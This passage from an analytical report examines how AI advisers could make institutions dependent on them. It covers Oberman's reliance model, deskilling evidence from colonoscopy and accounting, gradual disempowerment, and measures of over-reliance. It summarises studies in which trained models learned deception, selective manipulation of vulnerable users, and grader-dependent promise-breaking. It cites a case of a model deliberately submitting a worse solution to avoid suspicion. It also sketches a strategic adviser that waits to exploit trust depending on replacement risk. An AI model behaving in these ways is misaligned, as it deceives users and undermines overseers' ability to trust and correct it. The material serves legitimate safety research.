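Neither a cap nor a reset undoes past steering. Suppose the invented office's adviser recommends in every round that the office destroy its old case files, and a cap limits the chance that the office complies to 5% each round. The chance that the files are gone is 40% after 10 rounds and 90% after 45. If they are gone, resetting reliance to zero would not restore them.

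### How realistic the assumptions are

The incentive to cultivate reliance disappears if approval does not rise with reliance. Oberman assumes that it does but doesn't test this. The warning experiments give a little indirect support, since people who accepted more bad advice also tended to find it more helpful. But people may accept more advice from a system because they already like it, and some may resent a system they can't do without.

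The assumption that cultivating lowers approval could also be wrong. If users prefer flattery to a more useful answer from the start, c is zero or negative, and even an adviser with very little patience gains by cultivating. Shortening the sessions would then not remove the incentive.

The people in the model either follow the advice or ignore it, but real people can also learn from it. A driver who hears an odd recommendation might infer that there is traffic ahead and pick a third route. Oberman notes that people who can use advice this way can guarantee themselves at least as good an outcome as the person in the model, so the model may overstate how much control real people lose.

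Reliance in the model also never changes with the quality of the advice. Given what Jones and colleagues found about feedback, this is more realistic for the invented office, which almost never hears about wrongful payments, than for work where mistakes show up quickly and poor advice would reduce the adviser's influence.

A single figure for reliance doesn't show where it is concentrated. The invented office could meet a 50% cap on average while its reviewers accepted all of the adviser's advice on half of the claims, including all the most expensive ones. If the adviser slanted its advice only on those claims, the reviewers would accept it every time.

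An institution also differs from a single user in who controls the adviser's reward. Someone chatting with an assistant reads the advice, rates it and decides whether to keep using the assistant. In the invented office, reviewers read the advice, managers decide whether to renew the contract, and perhaps nobody rates the answers. The supplier would then gain from reliance mainly through renewals. It can plan for future renewals even if its AI system optimises only for the current claim.

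Oberman compares the model to economic work on switching costs, in which firms first charge low prices to win customers and later charge more to those who can't easily leave. But the model has one adviser and no competitors. Oberman also says the model's guarantees apply to a single relationship, and notes that the people who enforce an institution's cap may be users of the system.

### Evidence that approval shapes AI behaviour

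In spring 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT, after users complained that it was too flattering. OpenAI said the update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main signal limiting *sycophancy*, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. According to the newsletter article *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, some testers found the new version slightly "off", but the company launched it because tests with users were favourable.

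Users apparently liked the new version from the start, so in Oberman's terms c may have been negative, and even very short-sighted training would have favoured flattery. This fits OpenAI's diagnosis, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. One of OpenAI's remedies was to weight users' long-term satisfaction heavily. That should help if people come to regret being flattered and give lower ratings. But if satisfaction rises with reliance, as Oberman assumes, rewarding it over a longer period would strengthen the incentive to cultivate reliance. The episode is good evidence that approval can push a commercial system towards flattery, which is different from making people dependent.

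Flattery can also make advice worse in ways that are hard to see. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) had 60 people rank items by their usefulness in survival scenarios, discuss the ranking with GPT-4o and then submit a final version. The more of a participant's mistakes the assistant repeated in its advice, the worse the final ranking tended to be. Teaching participants about sycophancy made the assistant less likely to put items in exactly the same wrong positions, but did not significantly reduce how many mistakes it repeated overall. Koyuturk and colleagues caution that some of the repetition may come from how language models generate text rather than from a tendency to please.

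In Oberman's model, a message can build reliance even when it recommends what the person would have done anyway. An adviser that agrees with its users' first impressions might build reliance this way, and an office that looked only for changed decisions would miss it. However, Koyuturk and colleagues did not test whether agreement made people rely on the assistant more over time.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the assistant tried to book a ticket but got an error message that the user could not see. Users gave it bad ratings when it admitted the error, and it learned to claim falsely that the booking had succeeded. The researchers then used another AI model to filter harmful conversations out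 of the training data. This stopped the lying, but the assistant learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination.

In a therapy setting, only 2% of the simulated users rated the assistant well for encouraging harmful behaviour such as drug use. The assistant learned to encourage those users while giving the rest appropriate advice. Its scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity did not change. An office that tested its adviser on a random sample of cases could easily miss behaviour this selective.

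The background descriptions of these vulnerable users implied that they were gullible or already too dependent on the chatbot. Williams and colleagues report that the result did not require these descriptions, but the model still exploited users who were already vulnerable, and there was no sign that it made anyone more dependent. The experiment also offers little support for the long-term planning in Oberman's model. Most of the harmful behaviour appeared in conversations of one or two turns, and training over as many as ten did not clearly make it worse. The researchers attribute this to unstable training, so better methods might give a different result. All the users were also simulated, which may have made them easier to manipulate than real people.

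*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used language models to analyse 1.5 million real consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. It looked for three kinds of "disempowerment potential": the conversation might distort the user's beliefs, replace the user's value judgements, or take over actions that ought to reflect the user's values. Severe cases of each kind appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. Moderate or severe cases were most common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle (about 8%) and least common in technical areas such as software development (under 1%).

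The ratings in this study come closest to a real-world test of Oberman's assumption about approval. In a separate sample of over 500,000 user-rated interactions, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average. But the share was well below average when users showed signs of having acted against their own values, which often included expressions of regret. It stayed above average when users had adopted false beliefs. Approval may therefore correct the problem only when people notice that something has gone wrong.

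The incentive may also weaken before it affects the AI system. Developers often train a *preference model* to predict which responses people will favour, then use its scores to train the assistant. Sharma and colleagues tested one such model on 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering responses. Choosing the responses it scored highest did not substantially change the share that were disempowering. In this test, the preference model did little to prevent disempowerment, but it did not encourage it as the raw ratings might have.

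Moderate and severe cases became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not tell whether this was because the AI systems had changed or because different people were using them or leaving ratings. They analysed each conversation separately, so they could not see whether a user's reliance grew from week to week. The low rate in software development is not very reassuring for workplaces, because they did not measure whether people checked the AI's work.

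Oberman assumes an adviser that pursues approval. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested whether training makes real models aim for whatever their grader rewards. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single training run that included no safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents in which the automated grader rewarded completing tasks at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. They trained a second copy on documents that swapped what the grader rewarded and what the leadership wanted.

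Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool it needed to finish a coding task. The table shows how often each copy broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewards task completion | Believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Late in training, the model's honesty depended far more on what it believed the grader wanted than it had earlier. Similar training with scores based on user approval might produce the kind of adviser Oberman describes. But Højmark and colleagues studied an automated grader and mostly short coding tasks, and they did not measure whether anyone came to rely on the model. Their evidence that the tendency grows during training comes from one run, and the versions they tested are not the o3 that OpenAI released.

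### Earning trust in order to use it later

A misaligned adviser might earn trust by giving good advice until people stopped checking or could no longer manage without it, and then use its influence for a goal of its own. Højmark and colleagues distinguish models that pursue approval for its own sake from models that pursue it as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification or gaining influence later. A model of the second kind has no reason to keep pleasing its graders once they can't affect its goal. The researchers' method does not distinguish the two kinds, because both do what they believe is rewarded while somebody is grading them.

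A strategic adviser could build reliance by giving excellent advice every time, so users would see no warning in its record. It would be harder to spot than the adviser in Oberman's example, whose messages meant to build reliance are slightly worse than its best answers.

How long it would wait depends partly on how likely the office is to replace it. Suppose that it can exploit its influence only once, that its gain is proportional to ε, and that there is a fixed chance *r* in each round that the office replaces it first. If reliance grows as in Oberman's example, waiting another round pays as long as

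(1 − r)·(ε + η(1 − ε)) > ε

With η = 0.01 and a 1% chance of replacement per round, the adviser would wait until reliance reached about 50%. With a 10% chance, it would act when reliance was about 8% and people still ignored most of its advice. Replacing advisers often could therefore limit the damage, but it would help less if the new version had the same goal, because the reviewers' habits would carry over to it.

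The best objection to this scenario is that it requires a goal that lasts across many separate cases, and perhaps across several versions of the system. A system that pursues only the current round's approval gains nothing by waiting, and there may be no good reason to expect AI systems to have a longer-lasting goal. According to a well-known mathematical argument, seeking power is the best strategy for most possible goals, but critics such as the philosophers Thorstad and Tarsney reply that this result depends heavily on an assumption about which goals are likely. Oberman avoids that dispute by assuming only a narrow reward for approval, and accepts that the model therefore can't show that power-seeking is common across goals.

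This is a strong objection to predicting that advisers will behave strategically, but it doesn't rule the behaviour out, and it would be weaker if advisers kept more memory and worked on longer tasks. There is already some evidence of models adjusting their work to how a checker might see it. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's testing of Claude Mythos, in which the model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and then submitted a deliberately worse solution, stating that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". That was a single task, though, which is very different from giving good advice for years in order to exploit people's trust.

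### The lack of a documented institutional case

Nobody has yet documented an AI adviser or its maker cultivating the dependence of a whole institution. Ibrahim and colleagues used three language models to classify 1,339 reports in the AI Incident Database, and found that over-reliance accounted for a sustained share of incidents between 2015 and 2025. But they counted any case in which people relied on AI without adequate checking, whatever the cause. They discuss harm to institutions mainly as a risk, for example when hospitals adopt AI diagnosis without adequate ways to verify it.

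A convincing case would need to show that an institution's reliance had grown more than the quality of the advice justified, and that the adviser's behaviour or the product's design had caused this. The invented office could look for excess reliance in its own records if it also measured the advice's accuracy. To establish the cause, it would probably need to give similar groups of reviewers different versions of the adviser and follow them for months. Few institutions are likely to have done this, so the lack of documented cases is only weak evidence that cultivated dependence is rare.

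## How lost skills, staffing and contracts make reliance hard to reverse

An organisation can become dependent on an AI adviser even if nobody encourages it to. Reviewers who stop checking the AI's advice get less practice at deciding for themselves, and new staff may never learn how. Managers cut posts that no longer seem necessary and rebuild procedures around the system. Leaving the supplier then becomes expensive, and the organisation may have to keep up with rivals that delegate more. Researchers have measured some of these steps, but the argument about their possible effects on society as a whole is mostly theoretical.

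### Skills that people stop using

Research on skill retention suggests that unused cognitive skills fade faster than physical ones. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) cites simulator tests in which pilots who relied on cockpit automation kept their manual control better than the cognitive skills needed to fly by hand. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026), the skills that suffered included diagnosing failures and deciding what to do next. Reviewers of AI advice need similar skills.

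Long experience may not protect much against skill loss. Among 126 randomly selected airline pilots, recent practice was a better predictor of how well they flew a manual approach than total flight experience. Practice was not randomly assigned, so other differences between the pilots could explain part of this result.

Gan and Gan show that a better AI system can weaken an organisation's reason to pay staff to keep practising their skills. In their model, people and an automated checker both look for errors. The better the checker is, the fewer extra errors a skilled person catches while it is working, so the organisation spends less on skill. In one illustration, an organisation with a weak checker detects 86.8% of errors while the checker is working and 75.0% when it first fails. With a much better checker, the figures are 99.3% and 21.5%.

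The model's numbers are invented, but its mechanism works even if no one is complacent. The organisation in the model foresees the loss of skill and accepts it because that minimises its expected costs. It starts rebuilding skill as soon as the checker fails, and most of the gap closes within ten periods. The damage it suffers in the meantime depends on how long a period is.

### The colonoscopy studies

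The best-known evidence of skill loss from AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for *adenomas*, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021, the centres introduced an AI detection system that switched on or off automatically by date, so the doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others.

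The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the system arrived. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The study was observational, so something other than AI could have caused the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022. This freed up capacity, so the four centres took more patients from their waiting lists and did almost twice as many examinations in the second period. Those patients may have had fewer adenomas. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they could not adjust for everything. They also had no data on how long doctors spent looking, and busier doctors may have hurried.

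Even with the AI on, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than before they had any AI. This could be chance, but it could also be because the later patients had fewer adenomas. Margondai and colleagues mention another criticism, that the number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not fall, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill.

If AI did cause the fall, the doctors may have kept their skill and just made less effort on days without its help. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated and less focused. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over an average of almost 28 years. This matters to an institution that wants to switch its adviser off, because people could probably recover effort much faster than skill.

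*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that measured what happened after doctors stopped using AI. Each of the 13 doctors worked without AI, then with it, then without it again, for 5,013 examinations in total. The table shows how often they found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, a stand-in for the adenoma rate.

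| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after using AI than before. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days.

But the trial was too small to rule out a loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, its confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3% to roughly 23%, almost as large as the fall in Poland. AI also didn't help these doctors find more polyps, so they may never have relied on it. The less experienced doctors were still learning during the roughly two years they took part, which could have hidden a loss. Three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in the final phase.

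The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* describes another reassuring result. Okumura and colleagues followed doctors at one centre for three years and, across over 4,700 matched examinations, found no decline in performance on those done without AI. Some of the researchers had helped develop the AI system.

These later studies make a large, lasting loss of skill look less likely than the Polish result did on its own. But all the doctors kept doing the examinations themselves, and in two of the three studies they regularly did them without AI. By contrast, a reviewer in the invented benefits office might go years without deciding a claim alone.

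### New staff who never learn the task

People who start their careers with an AI adviser may never learn to do the work without it. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a randomised trial by Anthropic in which 52 software engineers completed a basic coding task, half of them with an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, the AI group scored 50% on average and the others 67%. The AI group did particularly badly on questions about diagnosing errors in code, the skill they would need to check an assistant's work. The trial shows that people learned less from one task in a single session, but it doesn't show how their skills would develop over a career.

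Whether people lose skills by using AI seems to depend a great deal on how they use it. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) summarises an experiment in which high-school students with unrestricted help from an AI tutor did better in mathematics practice but worse when they later worked alone. A version of the tutor that guided students through the work largely avoided this harm. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews a wider set of studies and finds effects on unaided ability that range from clearly negative to clearly positive. Its best explanation, which it presents as not established, is that people learn when they do the thinking themselves.

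Managers may also struggle to tell which junior staff have learned the job. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes a puzzle experiment in which people did better with AI than they did once they had to work alone. The ten reviewers in the invented office used to be caseworkers, but their replacements will not have been. If two of the original ten leave each year, after five years nobody in the office will ever have decided a claim without the adviser.

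None of this shows that AI makes people less capable in general. Margondai and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 57 studies, covering over 400,000 older adults, in which people who used more technology had a lower risk of cognitive impairment. That may be because people with healthier minds use more technology, but meta-analyses of classroom studies also found that calculators improved students' mathematical skills. An institution, however, needs people with specific skills. Staff at the invented office could have excellent general mental abilities and still not know how to decide benefit claims.

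### Switching the adviser off

The closest documented parallel to the invented office is an IT service firm that stopped using software for fixed-asset accounting, which tracks the value of things like buildings and equipment. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) reports that the firm's accountants had used the software for more than a decade and had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. According to iTnews' *AI and skillsets*, they could not complete the work without the software, which caused major problems for clients.

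The firm apparently did not foresee this. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023), a later paper on the case, concludes that neither workers nor managers may notice skills eroding while the automation is running. This is only one firm, and its software was not AI, but the same thing could easily happen with an AI adviser, because the work still gets done and nobody has a reason to test whether people could do it alone.

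In the invented benefits office, having too few reviewers would be a bigger problem than lost skill. If the office switched off the adviser, the backlog would grow by 800 claims a week even if the ten reviewers kept to their old pace of 20 claims each. If they were out of practice and managed only 15 each, it would grow by 850.

Hiring would not solve this quickly. If the invented office took six months to recruit and train 40 caseworkers, 20,800 claims would be waiting when they started. The office would then have 50 caseworkers again, which is only enough to keep up with new claims. With ten more, it could clear 200 old claims a week and finish the backlog in two years. Until then, its managers would have the right to switch the adviser off, but they could not do so and still pay people on time.

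An organisation that plans to retrain people after a failure needs spare skill to begin with. Gan and Gan work through a case in which people lose 10% of their skill each period and new training takes four periods to take effect. The organisation must start with 37% more skill than it needs, because three rounds of losses reduce 1.37 times the required skill to the required level.

Changes in procedure can make a return even slower. The invented office might have stopped updating its caseworkers' handbook when the adviser took over, because the supplier built each new rule into the system. New caseworkers would then have nothing reliable to learn from. The office might also have replaced its standard claim form with free-form messages that the adviser summarises, and a person would take longer to read these than the old forms.

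### Suppliers and competitors

The invented office would avoid most of this disruption if it could switch to another adviser. The US Department of Defense tried something similar in March 2026, when it labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over the company's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. The military had six months to phase out Anthropic's Claude models, which were already "widely embedded" in its platforms, according to Fortune's *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

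Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* reported that swapping one model for another on a classified network takes minutes, but retraining the people who rely on the old one takes much longer. Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) reported that some users delayed the switch, others prepared to go back to Claude in case the dispute ended, and recertifying systems could take months. Capacity's *Replacing Claude could take 18 months* (2026) attributed its estimate to users inside the department.

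It took about seven months. The department stopped using Claude in early October, according to the South Korean news report *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), which cites the BBC. The report says the delay was about two months and attributes it to the number of systems that contained Claude. Qué!'s *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic* (2026) says only that the delay was more than a month.

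The case is fairly good evidence that a determined institution can change its AI supplier faster than its own staff expect. The department expanded its work with OpenAI, Google and xAI at the same time, so the case doesn't show that it could work without AI. Few organisations have as much money or as many suppliers competing for their business. A small benefits office might also find that its supplier holds the records of past claims the office would need to test a replacement.

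Competition puts pressure on AI's users as well as its suppliers, since firms that delegate less may fall behind. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) also describes "anticipatory disinvestment", where firms and workers stop investing in a skill because they expect AI to take over the task. Skills could then disappear before AI is good enough to replace them.

A public benefits office has no competitors in the usual sense, but whoever sets its budget can compare it with other offices. With fifty caseworkers, the invented office would spend $100 per claim instead of $20, and its managers would have to explain why they were paying five times as much as the office in the next town.

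### The gradual disempowerment argument

Kulveit and colleagues apply this reasoning to whole economies, cultures and states. They argue that these systems serve people fairly well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, for example by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The systems also depend on human work and thinking, so the people who run them have a reason to keep others willing and able to take part.

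If AI can do the work, institutions need people less, and people's deliberate efforts to influence them also become less effective. A strike achieves little when the employer can use AI instead, and people without wages have less to spend. A state that gets most of its revenue from taxing AI profits has less reason to give its citizens a say. Losing influence in one area can weaken it in others. For example, companies that grow rich from AI can use their money to influence politics. Kulveit and colleagues believe that this loss of influence could eventually become irreversible, even if no AI system seeks power.

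People might not notice for a long time that they are losing control. In the milder scenario, the economy grows quickly and most people become richer, but they gradually lose influence over what it produces. In the worse one, they can no longer afford basic resources such as land and energy because AI systems outbid them.

The invented office has a small version of the same problem. If 50 caseworkers thought a new rule was cruel, they could object, resign or apply it leniently, and managers would have to take them seriously because nobody else could process the claims. Ten reviewers who mostly confirm recommendations have much less leverage. But caseworkers could also use their leverage to treat claimants badly, so the public is not always worse off without it.

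The main weakness of the argument is that nobody knows how much institutions' good behaviour depends on needing people. Democracies pay pensions to people who have stopped working and support others who never could, so law, votes and moral concern must have some influence. Supporters of the argument could reply that these commitments developed in societies that needed most of their citizens to work. Kulveit and colleagues say that institutions' dependence on people is easy to overlook because people have never seen a society without it. For the same reason, there is no direct evidence of what would happen if it went away.

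### Replies to the worry about dependence

People have long depended on tools and specialists. Few could grow their own food or judge a surgeon's technique, and most are better off relying on others for these things, so not every lost skill should be treated as a danger. But there are many surgeons, and they can criticise one another and train their successors. If hundreds of benefits offices use the same AI model, they may all make the same mistake at once. Sienicki and Sienicki raise this possibility for essential institutions that share models or infrastructure.

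Another reply is that competition and law can restore choice. Competition between suppliers helped the Department of Defense, but it only gives customers a choice between AI advisers. Competition between the customers themselves can put those that keep enough staff to work without an AI adviser at a disadvantage. Law could counteract this by making every competitor keep the same reserve of staff. The EU's AI Act requires organisations to assign competent people to oversee high-risk systems, but Gan and Gan point out that it does not specify how those people should stay competent once AI does the routine work. Aviation and nuclear regulators go further by requiring recent practice.

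Delegation can also be reversed if somebody pays for it, and the price may be lower than it seems. In Gan and Gan's illustration, an organisation with the best checker could, for about 15% more than its lowest possible cost, keep enough skill to detect at least half of all errors during any failure. In the invented office, 40 extra caseworkers would cost $80,000 a week, while the adviser saves $1.5 million a week by preventing 150 mistakes that would each cost $10,000. The office could therefore keep every caseworker and society would still be much better off.

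However, claimants and taxpayers get most of that $1.5 million, while the office pays the salaries from its own budget. In most weeks, the 40 people in reserve would seem to have nothing to do. The fact that a reserve is affordable is therefore a strong argument against the claim that dependence is inevitable, but a weaker one against the claim that it is likely.

### When dependence becomes loss of control

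A dependent institution loses effective control when it can no longer notice bad advice and then either replace the adviser or do the work itself before the harm becomes unacceptable. Control can also fail because managers who would get the blame for a backlog may prefer to leave a bad adviser running.

One measure of how much control an institution has lost is how bad the advice would have to get before switching it off made sense. Suppose that in the invented office, a wrong decision costs $10,000 and an undecided claim costs $5,000. Without the adviser, ten caseworkers would decide 200 claims a week, get 40 of them wrong and leave 800 undecided, at a total cost of $4.4 million. If reviewers accept everything, the adviser would have to get 44% of claims wrong to cost as much, which is close to the 50% that a coin toss would get wrong.

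If the invented office still had its 50 caseworkers, it would decide better without the adviser once the adviser got more than 20% of claims wrong. With only ten, it would have a reason to keep following an adviser that got 30% wrong, even though everyone knew the old caseworkers had done better. A second supplier that could take over within a week would remove most of this problem, unless its adviser had the same fault.

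Such a loss of control may still be temporary. Sienicki and Sienicki call disempowerment permanent only when people have no realistic way to regain their influence. The invented office could recover in two and a half years, though its claimants would suffer greatly in the meantime. Recovery would be much harder if every other office had made the same cuts, because there would be no experienced caseworkers to hire. It might become impossible if the institutions that could pay for retraining had also stopped responding to the public. For this reason, Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to estimate how much influence people have already lost.

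### The November 2026 dispute over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026, leaders of several AI companies argued publicly about whether people should ever hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Axios (November 2026), in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will do this and, in many cases, should. It also cited past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about handing life-critical decisions to AI. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, argued for keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic. Anthropic said it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

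Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favours surrendering human free will, Newsweek reported in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (November 2026). He said that AI should stay subject to democratic processes, and distinguished AI governing society from AI completing a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

Amodei's distinction is easy to apply to a car, since the passenger chooses the destination and can see whether the car gets there. It is harder to apply to the hypothetical benefits office. Deciding each claim is a task, but where the rules are vague, the adviser's thousand recommendations a week determine in practice who counts as eligible. A legislature could rewrite the rules, but it would need people who could tell whether the adviser was following the new ones.

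The leaders were also arguing about a deliberate choice, whereas Kulveit and colleagues describe a loss of influence that can happen without anyone choosing it. Wang, Altman and Amodei could all sincerely want humans to stay in charge while their companies compete to sell systems that make it cheaper to employ fewer people who can make decisions.

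## Measuring reliance one decision at a time

To find out whether reviewers rely too much on AI advice, an office needs to know what they would have decided without it. Researchers usually ask people to decide before they see the advice, then check which recommendations changed their minds and whether the new decisions were better. This works well for yes-or-no questions with known answers but is hard to apply to ordinary office work.

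### Deciding before and after the advice

In the basic design, a person gives a first answer, sees the advice and then gives a final answer. This design comes from research on human advisers. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used some version of it.

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, asked 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each participant classified 16 reviews from the text alone, then saw an AI system's prediction for each and could change their answer. They earned 12 cents for every correct final answer and got no feedback on their performance during the task.

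Researchers can calculate three simple measures from such data:

*agreement rate = final answers that match the advice ÷ all answers*

*switch rate = answers changed to match the advice ÷ first answers that differed from the advice*

*weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)*

The weight of advice measures reliance on numerical advice. If a caseworker first estimates a claimant's monthly income at $2,000, the adviser estimates $3,000 and the caseworker settles on $2,800, the weight is 0.8. A weight of 0 means the caseworker ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely.

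None of these measures depends on whether the advice was right. A weight of 0.8 is good if the claimant earns $3,000 and bad if they earn $2,000. A high switch rate is sensible if the adviser is right in most disagreements and harmful if it is usually wrong. The agreement rate has another problem, which is that it includes cases where the advice made no difference. In the invented benefits office, a caseworker who never looked at the advice would still agree with it on 770 of 1,000 claims.

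### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

Schemmer and colleagues therefore propose two ratios, one for good advice and one for bad:

*relative AI reliance = wrong first answers corrected after right advice ÷ all wrong first answers followed by right advice*

*relative self-reliance = right first answers kept despite wrong advice ÷ all right first answers followed by wrong advice*

Both ratios run from 0 to 1, and a perfect reviewer would score 1 on each. A low score on the first indicates under-reliance, and a low score on the second indicates over-reliance. The ratios exclude cases where the person and the adviser agreed from the start, because nobody can tell whether the person relied on the advice or on their own judgement.

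Either ratio can be misleading on its own. Participants in the hotel experiment who saw only the prediction had a relative AI reliance of 29.6% and a relative self-reliance of 71.9%. Schemmer and colleagues take the second figure as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. But participants also gave in to wrong advice 28.1% of the time, almost as often as they accepted right advice. They seem to have been reluctant to change their minds whether the advice was right or wrong. Somebody who switched at random in 29% of disagreements would have scored about the same.

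A second group also saw which words had influenced the prediction. They accepted correct advice 38.9% of the time and incorrect advice 30.6% of the time, so they may have been slightly better at telling the two apart. The improvement in relative AI reliance was borderline statistically significant, and the two groups' final accuracy did not differ significantly.

These percentages may not apply to more accurate advisers. The AI system normally classified 86% of reviews correctly, but the researchers chose reviews so that it was right about only half of them. They also did not tell participants how accurate it was.

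### When human review adds nothing

Suppose that reviewers in the invented office judge each claim before they see the advice. They are as accurate as the old caseworkers, and their errors are again independent of the adviser's. After seeing the advice, they accept it on 180 of the 190 claims where only the adviser is right, and keep their own judgment on 10 of the 40 where only they are right.

| First judgement and advice (invented office) | Claims | Reviewer approves advice | Reviewer overrides | Final decision right |
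|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 760 | 760 | 0 | 760 |
| Only adviser right | 190 | 180 | 10 | 180 |
| Only reviewer right | 40 | 30 | 10 | 10 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 980 | 20 | 950 |

Relative AI reliance is 180/190, or 0.95, and relative self-reliance is 10/40, or 0.25. The approval rate is 98%. Final accuracy is 95%, which is 15 percentage points higher than the caseworkers achieved alone but the same as the adviser would achieve without reviewers. A manager who saw only the accuracy, the approval rate and the relative AI reliance might conclude that human review was working well.

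The reviewers don't improve overall accuracy because their ten bad overrides cancel out their ten good ones. In a yes-or-no decision, an override either corrects a mistake or creates one, so human review improves accuracy only if more than half of the overrides are right. These reviewers do have some skill, because if they had overridden 20 claims picked at random from the 230 on which they first disagreed with the adviser, only three or four of the overrides would have been right. But they would need to do better than they did to justify the cost of reviewing.

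This assumes that all mistakes are equally bad. If the good overrides mostly saved people from losing their rent money and the bad ones mostly led to small overpayments, the review could be worth having even though accuracy did not change.

### Relying too much and choosing badly

The reviewers in this example could improve by accepting less advice overall or by getting better at choosing which advice to accept. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) show how to separate these two improvements in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*.

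They define the *reliance level* as the probability that a person chooses the AI's answer when it differs from their own. In the invented office, reviewers choose the AI's answer on 210 of the 230 claims where the two differ, so their reliance level is 0.91. An ideal reviewer would choose it on only the 190 claims where the AI was right, which gives 0.83. By this definition, the reviewers over-rely because their level is higher than the ideal reviewer's.

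Guo and colleagues then compare four levels of performance, measured here as accuracy:

| Performance level | What it measures | Invented office |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, *R₀* | The better of always following the adviser and always following one's own judgement | 95% |
| Benchmark, *R* | The best possible choice between the two answers on each claim | 99% |
| Constrained benchmark, *Rᵐ* | The best possible choices at the reviewers' actual reliance level | 97% |
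| Actual performance, *B* | What the reviewers achieve | 95% |

The constrained benchmark is 97% because a reviewer who accepts the advice in 210 disagreements must accept at least 20 wrong recommendations. The two kinds of loss are

*reliance loss = (R − Rᵐ) ÷ (R − R₀)*

*discrimination loss = (Rᵐ − B) ÷ (R − R₀)*

Both are 0.5 in the invented office. The reviewers lose half of the possible gain from human review by accepting too much advice, and the other half by overriding the wrong claims. The next table compares them with reviewers who behave differently.

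| Invented reviewers | Reliance level | Accuracy | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | 1.00 | 95.0% | 1.0 | 0 |
| Override 20 claims, half of them rightly | 0.91 | 95.0% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Override 40 disagreements picked at random | 0.83 | 92.4% | 0 | 1.65 |
| Override exactly the adviser's 40 correctable mistakes | 0.83 | 99.0% | 0 | 0 |

The reviewers who override at random have the ideal reliance level but the worst accuracy. Just telling staff to override more often could therefore make an office's decisions worse. Reviewers who approve everything have no discrimination loss, but only because they never try to tell good advice from bad.

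These figures depend on a generous benchmark. To reach 99%, a reviewer would have to know who was right in every disagreement, and the case file may not contain enough information to tell. Guo and colleagues treat this kind of benchmark as an upper limit. They get a lower limit by grouping similar cases and finding the best rule for each group.

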